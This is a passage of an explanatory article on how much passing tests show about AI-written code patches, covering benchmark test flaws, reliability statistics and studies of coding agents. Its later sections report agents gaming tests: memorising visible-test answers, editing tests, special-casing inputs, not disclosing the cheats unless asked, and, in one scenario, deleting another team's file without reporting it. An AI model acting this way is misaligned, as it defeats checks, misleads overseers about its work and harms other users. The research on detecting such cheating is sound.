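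For the other 52 rejected patches, they used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether the issue requires the behaviour that the failing test checks. The verdict was yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14. Shen and colleagues report that the strengthened tests reject 16.7% of all passing Django patches. If their 60 rejected patches are typical, about 1.7% of passing Django patches clearly violate the issue as written, or about 5.6% if the unclear ones are included.

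These are rough figures from one project. A single AI model made the judgments, and the researchers say a person should redo them. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product has AI models review code, and relabelling a patch as correct makes any reviewer that accepted it look more accurate. They acknowledge this risk, and point out that they checked every label and that some of the relabelling went the other way.

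Most of the large gap between 16.7% and 1.7% comes from the difference between what an issue says and what its reporter wants. People who report a bug describe what went wrong for them, but they don't list everything they want to keep working. Patches therefore fail their users more often than a count of violations of the written issue suggests, but less often than a count of every departure from the original fix suggests, because the original developer also made arbitrary choices. The numeric Django password falls somewhere between a violation of the issue and an arbitrary difference from the original fix.

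### Tests that reject correct work

Tests that are too strict lower scores by rejecting correct changes. To look for such tests in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one specific implementation. For example, one issue was a request to make Pylint's diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses a different name crashes the tests before they start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for changes the agent hadn't been asked to make. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three, and models often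 fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks it represents make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR had its maintainers review some patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a rejected patch was valid. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because with so few issues the true share could easily be as high as 18%.

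OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and an automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) being judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. From these two results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

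The two reviews differed most on how many tasks had tests that were too weak. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because reviewers saw only the flagged tasks and the engineers' figure counts a task only if weak tests were its most common label. Yu and colleagues found a much bigger effect on the same benchmark by trying to get wrong patches past the tests, which is generally an easier way to show that a test is weak than reading it.

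Weak tests raise an agent's benchmark score by accepting wrong patches, and overly strict tests lower it by rejecting correct ones. These errors can cancel out, so the overall score can be about right even when many individual results are wrong. If an agent attempts 100 tasks and the tests accept ten wrong patches and reject ten correct ones, the score is exactly right, but 20 of the results are wrong. Such a score may be good enough for comparing two models, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to merge a particular patch.

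### Why one average would be misleading

It's tempting to combine all these results into one number, but they measure different things:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, full test suites | Fails a project test that the original fix passes | 877 passing patches | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate from inspection | Definitely wrong | The same 877 patches | 11% |
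| Yu and colleagues | Fails the strengthened tests | 11,041 passing patches | 19.8% |
| METR | A maintainer would request changes, for any reason | All attempts at 95 tasks | 24.2 points, relative to human patches |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Flawed tests or description | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Tests too weak | 731 tasks | 4.1% or 9.4% |

Some rows count patches and others count tasks. A task can have weak tests even if no wrong patch has passed them, because every agent may have solved it correctly. A percentage of passing patches is also different from a drop in score. The top agent in Yu and colleagues' study lost 16.6 percentage points, which was 21% of its passing patches because it had originally passed 78.8% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues decline to calculate a pooled rate for such reasons.

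The first four rows all draw on SWE-bench Verified and its 12 projects, and most of them take the original fix as the standard, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another. Companies' private code might have much worse tests, or requests that leave out more. None of the four was designed to look for security flaws, and a patch can contain one even if it does everything its users want.

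### Newer models and real projects

The patches in the first four rows date from 2025 or earlier. Yu and colleagues stopped collecting data at the end of 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from benchmarks designed to grade patches as a maintainer would.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and grading criteria. They marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grade combines held-out tests with the maintainers' criteria, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

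Blockers can concern design as well as behaviour. One task is to add a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the current behaviour can't distinguish the two versions. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place, so the maintainer refuses to merge Claude's version.

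Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on the harder version of the benchmark in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) also used must-pass criteria, with 100 tasks by practising engineers, and the same two models led with 67.3% and 63.7%. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

These scores show that the newest models often fall short of what maintainers want, at least on tasks chosen to be difficult. But they can't be used to calculate how often a patch passes its tests but is still wrong. A score of 45.5% combines partial credit with zeros, and a zero can come from failing either an ordinary test or a criterion that no test covers. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents.

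Evidence from real projects is scarcer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,262 changes that coding agents submitted to make software faster. The researchers re-ran 30 that the projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover, though such a change isn't always a mistake. Thirty is a small sample, and speed is an unusual kind of request. But only 11% of the 1,262 changes came with a performance test or benchmark, so for most of the others, passing the tests was no evidence that the software had become faster.

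## How much confidence can a run of passes give?

Suppose a function has passed all 300 of its tests. Under certain conditions, we can use that record to calculate an upper limit on how often the function will fail in use. We can also calculate the chance that a change is correct if it passes its tests. This chance depends heavily on how often the change's author writes correct code.

### The rule of three

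Let f be the function's failure rate, meaning the share of real uses in which it gives a wrong result. If each test is an independent random sample of real use, one test passes with probability 1 − f, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. If f is 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So after 300 passes, either the failure rate is below about 1% or an event with less than a one-in-twenty chance has happened.

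To get the limit for any number of tests, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so nf ≈ 3 and f ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 passes the bound is 1%, and for 30,000 it is 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000 uses. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use the same rule to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial experienced.

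The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 passes, the true rate might be zero, or it might be 0.9%. At 0.9%, a service with 100,000 daily uses would fail 900 times a day. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if an AI model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a benchmark of 520 independent prompts will miss the problem 59% of the time.

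### What the bound assumes

Few test suites are random samples of real use. Testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, or the ones that come to mind first, and attackers don't choose inputs at random either.

In an established shop, perhaps one page view in 5,000 is of a product with no ratings, which makes the product page crash. A test using 300 randomly chosen page views would pass 94% of the time, and the 1% bound would be true, since the real failure rate is 0.02%. But if a new shop installs the same software and half its page views are of unrated products, the failure rate there will be 50%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues for this reason that a reliability claim must specify whose use it covers.

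Zhao also separates testing to find faults from testing to measure how often software fails. A 1984 study of nine IBM products by Adams showed that the number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Testers can use a suite full of difficult cases to measure reliability, but they have to weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice, and they often don't know those frequencies.

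The tests also need to be independent. Running the same test 300 times on a program that always behaves the same way is no better than running it once, and running 300 slight variations may not be much better. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 300 tests come in groups of ten and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The suite is equivalent to about 158 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

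An imperfect oracle also weakens the bound. If it detects only half of all failures, 300 clean tests bound the rate of detected failures at 1%, so the bound on the total failure rate is 2%. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, such as an average that includes spam ratings, no number of clean tests can bound how often that kind occurs. Even an oracle that detects every failure may record too little about each one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They found that records which don't distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

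Finally, the bound applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied what to do after a repair. Their example was nuclear reactor shutdown software that had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. That takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. If the software fails one, engineers fix the fault. Making the repaired version pass the full test again, with no credit for earlier passes, seems strict.

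Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test after a repair can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure. An early failure suggests that the software is poor and may have other faults. By their calculation, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version should handle another 5,635 without failing. If it fails at the end of the first test, 2,033 more are enough. Repeating the original test after every failure also means that a bad system will eventually pass by luck.

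The calculation assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a new fault, which is generous for ordinary software changes and especially for new features. If an agent edits a program every day, yesterday's 30,000 passes support a claim about today's version only to the extent that someone can argue the edit didn't change the tested behaviour.

### One failure in a billion hours

Life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, has to be far more reliable than the software for a web shop. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reported that the usual requirement for such systems was a failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours.

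For software that runs continuously, the rule of three applies to hours instead of tests. To show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years with one copy running. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its first failure would take over 1.1 million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They add that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

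They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and then extend the trend. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testing can't establish independence at the level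 required. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and any two of the three fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and testers who took this as proof of independence would think the system over 300 times more reliable than it is.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that is updated with evidence. They showed that someone who has seen a program run for t hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The chance of it running for another m hours is about t/(t + m), so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about a 0.1% chance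 of running for another million.

Anyone who is much more confident than this after a thousand-hour test must have been confident already. For example, someone who then gives the program an even chance of surviving a million hours must have believed nearly the same before the test, for reasons other than the test. Since people can disagree about which beliefs to start with, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers a range of them and calculates the most pessimistic result.

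### Claims that testing can support

Despite these arguments, testing can still support modest reliability claims. The reactor software was only required to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. A few thousand realistic simulations were enough to support that claim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since published a method for estimating such failure probabilities in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017).

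Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that faster computers have made it practical to support stronger claims by testing. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's setup ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including the time to check the answers, so one core could finish in about four hours. Some simple programs can even be tested on every possible input. At the same speed per core, a 32-core computer could do this in under four hours for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes/no settings.

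He also explains why a modest figure is useful. Suppose an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate part fails. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100 and the separate part 1 in 100,000. Engineers who assume that the program is almost perfect will work on the separate part. But if testing shows only that the program fails at most 1 time in 100, the program and its backup could fail together with probability 1 in 10,000, if their failures are independent. The engineers should then work on the program and its backup first, because that risk is ten times larger.

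The table applies the rule of three to several claims, all at 95% confidence.

| Claim: fails less than once in | Clean testing needed | Is it practical? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uses | 300 tests | Yes, for most programs |
| 10,000 uses | 30,000 tests | Yes, if a computer can run the tests and judge the results |
| 1 million uses | 3 million tests | Yes, if each test is also fast |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | Yes; 100 copies take about two weeks |
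| 1 million hours | 3 million hours | Barely; 1,000 copies take about four months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | No; 10,000 copies take 34 years |

Ashmore himself says that testing for millions of hours is "stretching the bounds of plausibility". It also matters whether a failure rate is measured per input or per hour. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second and fails on one in a million would fail about every 28 hours. But Butler and Finelli accept that testers could demonstrate extreme reliability for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second.

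Renting thousands of computers is now easy, so running enough tests is often less difficult than making them realistic. To support a claim of one failure in a million uses, the test inputs must include situations that occur once in a million uses, in about the right proportion, and the oracle must have the right answer for each. Few teams know their users well enough to choose such inputs. For most software, testing can probably support a claim no stronger than about one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 uses.

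### The chance that a passing change is correct

Someone who has to accept or reject a change also wants to know whether it is correct at all. This depends on how likely it was to be correct before anyone tested it. Let p be the share of correct changes among those the author submits, a the chance that a correct change passes, and b the chance that a wrong one passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a passing change is correct is:

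pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose every correct change passes, so a = 1, and a fifth of wrong ones do, so b = 0.2. If half of an agent's changes are correct, 500 correct changes and 100 wrong ones pass out of every 1,000. A passing change is correct with probability 500/600, or 83%. If only a tenth of a weaker agent's changes are correct, 100 correct ones and 180 wrong ones pass, and the probability is 36%. The tests are equally good in both cases, but most of the weaker agent's passing changes are wrong.

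*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern on two sets of programming problems with limited tests: less accurate models had higher rates of false passes. A team that moves from easy requests to hard ones should expect the same effect, because p falls even if the agent and the quality of the tests stay the same.

How informative a pass is depends on the ratio of a, the chance that a correct change passes, to b, the chance that a wrong one does. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and a pass is not evidence either way. Tests with wrong expected values can push the ratio below 1, and then a pass makes the change less likely to be correct. *CVeDRL* (2026) derives that passing an AI-written test raises confidence only if the chance that the test's expected result is valid exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c is the average branch coverage.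 At full coverage, that chance must exceed one half.

The value b is the share of wrong changes that pass the tests, whereas most studies of SWE-bench Verified report the share of passing changes that are wrong. We can roughly estimate b from the strengthened tests of Yu and colleagues, which cut the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. If those tests were always right, 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong, including 16.6% that passed the original tests. That makes b about 44%, although only 21% of the passing patches were wrong. If another agent got only a tenth of its patches right and b were the same, only about 20% of its passing patches would be correct. The strengthened tests also reject some patches that are arguably fine, so the true b may be lower.

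The value of b also depends on how often the wrong changes fail. With n independent tests drawn from real use, a change that fails in a share f of uses passes them all with probability (1 − f)^n. For a change that fails in 1% of uses, 160 tests bring b down to 0.2. For one that fails in 0.01% of uses, the same 160 tests leave b at 0.98. If half of all changes were correct and the other half failed this rarely, passing all 160 tests would raise the chance that a change is correct only from 50% to 50.4%.

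## What happens when the author aims at the tests, or writes them?

The calculations so far describe an author who submits a change once and pays no attention to the tests. Coding agents usually run the tests, read the error messages and edit the code until everything passes, and they often write some of the tests too. Both practices make a pass weaker evidence, because the check is no longer independent of the author.

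### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent can't solve a task, so every patch it produces is wrong, and each patch has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k patches passes is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 5% for one attempt, 51% for 14 and 92% for 50. To keep that chance at 5% for 50 attempts, the tests would have to let through only about one wrong patch in 1,000.

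Someone who sees only the final patch doesn't know how many attempts came before it. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks at the first attempt and can't solve the other half, and each wrong patch independently has a 5% chance of passing the tests. By Bayes' theorem, a passing patch is then correct with probability 95% if the agent gets one attempt per task, but only 52% if it gets up to 50.

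Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that repeats the same misunderstanding 50 times gains nothing from the extra attempts. But an agent that reads each error message learns something about what the tests check, so its later attempts may be more likely to pass than its first, whether or not they are closer to being right.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks that shows both effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o revised their patches using the results of AI-written tests, and the researchers checked the patches with held-out tests that the models never saw. Before revision, 229 of Claude's patches passed the AI-written tests, but 50 of those failed the held-out tests. After revision, 251 passed the AI-written tests, but 64 of those failed the held-out tests. The net gain was 22 passing patches, of which 8 also passed the held-out tests and 14 failed them. GPT-4o's net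 gain was also 22, of which 9 passed the held-out tests and 13 failed. Revision therefore helped both models, which are now old, but most of the additional passes were false.

### Why the first patch to pass is often wrong

Repeated attempts do more harm when wrong patches that pass the tests are more common. They were extremely common for the repair tools that preceded coding agents. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examines two such tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 defects in eight open-source projects. The tools couldn't have produced a correct patch for 45 of the defects. Most of the other 24 had only one correct patch within the tools' reach, and none had more than four. Among the patches the tools could test within 12 hours, those that passed typically outnumbered the correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by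 a thousand to one.

The PHP interpreter was an exception. Its test suite had about ten times as many tests as that of any other project in the study, and there were only tens of passing patches for each correct one. Better tests helped, but a patch chosen at random from those that passed would probably still have been wrong.

Long and Rinard also let the tools try more kinds of edits in more places. The tools could then generate correct patches for more defects, but they often repaired fewer. This happened because they had more candidates to test in the same time and were more likely to find a wrong patch that passed the tests before they reached the correct one.

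In their standard configuration, SPR and Prophet could generate a correct patch for 19 defects. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of these with SPR and 15 with Prophet. Both tools succeeded this often because they tried the most promising patches first. SPR ranked patches by hand-written rules, and Prophet ranked them with a model trained on patches written by people. The tests eliminated most candidates, but much of the tools' accuracy came from information outside the test suite.

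Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios are specific to those older tools. A modern agent reads the issue and the surrounding code, which gives it a far better idea of what to try than any fixed ranking could. But its results still depend on how good its guesses are. If it has misunderstood the task and keeps trying patches until something passes, the patches it finds will mostly be wrong.

### SpecBench: visible and held-out tests

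*Reward hacking* means raising a measured score in ways that don't serve the measurement's purpose. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of it occurs when an agent builds a whole program and can run some of the tests any number of times.

The benchmark's 30 tasks range in size from a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' own version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests then check the same features in combination. For a database program, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. The researchers call the visible score minus the held-out score the reward hacking gap.

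Nearly every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

The gap between visible and held-out pass rates was larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. But the trend is loose, with an R² of 0.21 (1 is a perfect fit), so program size is a poor guide to the gap in any particular case.

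The most blatant example came from a task to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates source code into a program a computer can run. The agent used an existing compiler to find out what each visible test program should output, and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only recognised each test program and produced the stored answer. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones.

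Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The run's search procedure kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table. A procedure that selects for passing tests will tend to pick a cheat even if the agent rarely produces one.

Zhao and colleagues found that giving agents more steps didn't reliably shrink the gap, and in some settings the gap grew. The trend was clearer in an earlier version of their study, in which agents tried to make small programs for graphics chips run faster. The agents could measure the speed of each program by itself, but the goal was to speed up a whole training job that used it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the agents' own measure was 26 percentage points higher than the share in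 which the training job sped up. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points.

### Is every gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues count any gap above zero as reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests add no requirements, because the specification already covers the combinations, and that their reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. An agent that built what the specification describes would also pass both.

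An agent can also fall short of a specification without aiming at the tests, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Suppose each of three database features works in 90% of the situations where a query might need it. If the failures are independent, a query that needs all three works only 73% of the time. Even a programmer who had never seen the visible tests would have a gap of 17 percentage points between queries that need one feature and queries that need all three.

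Several of SpecBench's results suggest that ordinary failures of this kind explain much of the gap. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical case was a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as we would expect if the main problem were a lack of ability.

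Another experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents were only neglecting what the visible tests left out, this should have closed most of the gap on every task. It cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks, apparently because the agents found the combinations hard to get right even when they could test them.

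In the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, which is a separate requirement and not a combination of features. Zhao and colleagues ran the tests on a compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision. Its developers had used a different suite of over 900 programs, all of them valid, and had never optimised the compiler for SpecBench. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking under human guidance, but it looks more like the problem with the invoice tests, which also left out inputs that should fail.

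The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to accept the database program, since a database that fails two-thirds of realistic queries is useless either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because an instruction not to memorise answers might have prevented the lookup table but wouldn't help an agent that can't make joining and grouping work together.

### Tests that an honest agent can't pass

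*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates cheating from lack of ability by giving agents tasks in which the tests contradict the description. Suppose the described task is to compute the average of a list, but an altered test passes only if the result for [2, 4, 9] is 6. A correct function returns 5 and fails. An agent can pass only by departing from the description, so an honest agent should score zero however capable it is.

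The researchers altered tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. In the "one-off" version of a task, they changed one expected value. In the "conflicting" version, they added a copy of an existing test with a different expected value, so the two contradicted each other. In the main experiments, they instructed agents to give the description priority, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

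GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case, or interfered with how the test compared results. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. SpecBench found that its gap was smaller for more capable models. This is another reason to doubt that the two benchmarks measure the same thing.

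The conflicting tasks give the safer figure for SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues checked that the original human fix fails every altered test, but they didn't prove that each altered test contradicts the issue. As the numeric Django password showed, issues leave out a lot of detail. If an issue doesn't specify the value that a one-off test requires, an agent that returns this value has departed from the original fix but perhaps not from the request. This ambiguity can't excuse an agent that passes a conflicting task, because the task includes two tests that require different results for the same input.

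The cheating rate also depended heavily on the working conditions:

- **Instructions:** Stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the effect was much smaller, from 66% to 54%.
- **Access to the tests:** Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them preserved honest performance and stopped the editing, but not the other methods.
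- **Further attempts:** Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.
- **A way out:** When agents could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

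All these rates describe what agents do when they can't succeed honestly. They don't show what share of ordinary passes comes from cheating, which also depends on how often an agent meets a task it can't solve or a test that is wrong. OpenAI's audits found that wrong tests aren't rare, at least in benchmarks.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks to three newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. In every cheat, the model wrote a special case for the tested input. A special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests, and none of the models passed a conflicting task. On the one-off tasks alone, Sonnet's rate was 43%. The tools and instructions differed from those in the main ImpossibleBench experiments, so comparing these rates with GPT-5's 2.9% wouldn't show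 whether models have become better or worse.

Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced cheating. On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the standard instructions. It cheated 8 times when Ghosh added that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times with either a sentence about a human reviewer or "This session is recorded", and once with an instruction not to write special cases for the tests. Its success on unaltered tasks barely changed. The last instruction worked best and mentioned no observer, so the prospect of detection probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

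Repeated failure doesn't explain all the cheating either. In 16 of the 55 cheats by the three models, the agent wrote the special case before running any test. It read the test file, found the expected value that contradicted the description, and fitted the code to that value. Limiting the number of attempts would not have prevented these cheats.

Ghosh also compared ways to detect the cheats afterwards. When he asked the agents for a final report, they disclosed the special case in all 55 runs. Sonnet and Opus disclosed it in none of their 52 runs in the text they wrote without being asked. An AI reviewer caught all 55 cheats, and fixed rules caught 27. But these were single-function problems, in which a special case is easy to see. In ImpossibleBench, AI reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks and only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

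In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on more ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

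Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. With differences this large, the same test result can be much better evidence from one agent than from another, and a team that switches to a cheaper model may weaken its checks even if its tests stay the same.

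Other measurements confirm that the problem is widespread, though its frequency varies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A person or an AI model usually has to judge whether an agent has cheated, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

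A low cheating rate doesn't mean that passing changes are correct. The agent that wrote the invoice function never saw the tests and did nothing dishonest.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

Suppose the shop's agent misreads the request about invoices as "let signed-in users fetch an invoice by its number", and then writes the tests as well. One test might have Ben request invoice 1041, which belongs to another user, and expect the PDF. Because the test is based on the same misreading, the faulty function passes it, and a correct function, which checks that the invoice belongs to Ben, would fail.

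Agents rely on their own tests most when they have no others. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave three coding agents 307 written program descriptions, with no existing code or tests, and then ran functional and security tests that the agents hadn't seen. They found that agents wrote their own tests and submitted their work as soon as those passed.

The researchers examined 30 of the agents' failures in detail. The agents had mostly used their extra rounds to fix problems that stopped a program from running, such as missing imports, and had not fixed the faults that the hidden tests caught. Many programs had protection against malicious input that blocked only some attacks. If the agent's own tests included only those attacks, the tests all passed and the agent had no reason to revise the protection.

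Revising the code based on such tests may even have made it worse. Two of the agents, OpenHands and Codex, used the same model, and OpenHands did worse overall. On the Python tasks where OpenHands revised its code, about 15% of the total, it fell up to 6 points further behind. But those tasks may have been harder. Patir and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks of this kind, since agents in an established project can use its existing tests and feedback from people.

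*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measured how often an agent's test and fix are both wrong. The agent, OpenHands with GPT-5-mini, worked on real software issues and wrote a fix and a test for each. The researchers counted a test as wrong if it rejected the original human fix or didn't fail on the unrepaired code. About 28% of the tests and 38% of the fixes were wrong. Both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, 1.87 times the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. When the test was wrong, the fix was also wrong in 72% of cases.

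The paper attributes this overlap to the test and the fix sharing a misinterpretation of what the program should do. That is plausible, but some overlap would occur anyway because some issues are harder than others. Suppose half the issues are easy, with errors in 5% of tests and 10% of fixes, and half are hard, with errors in 50% of tests and 67% of fixes. The overall error rates would be about the same as in the study, and even if the errors were independent within each half, both the test and the fix would be wrong in 17% of cases. Whichever explanation is right, the agent's own test is least reliable on the issues where its fix is most likely to be wrong.

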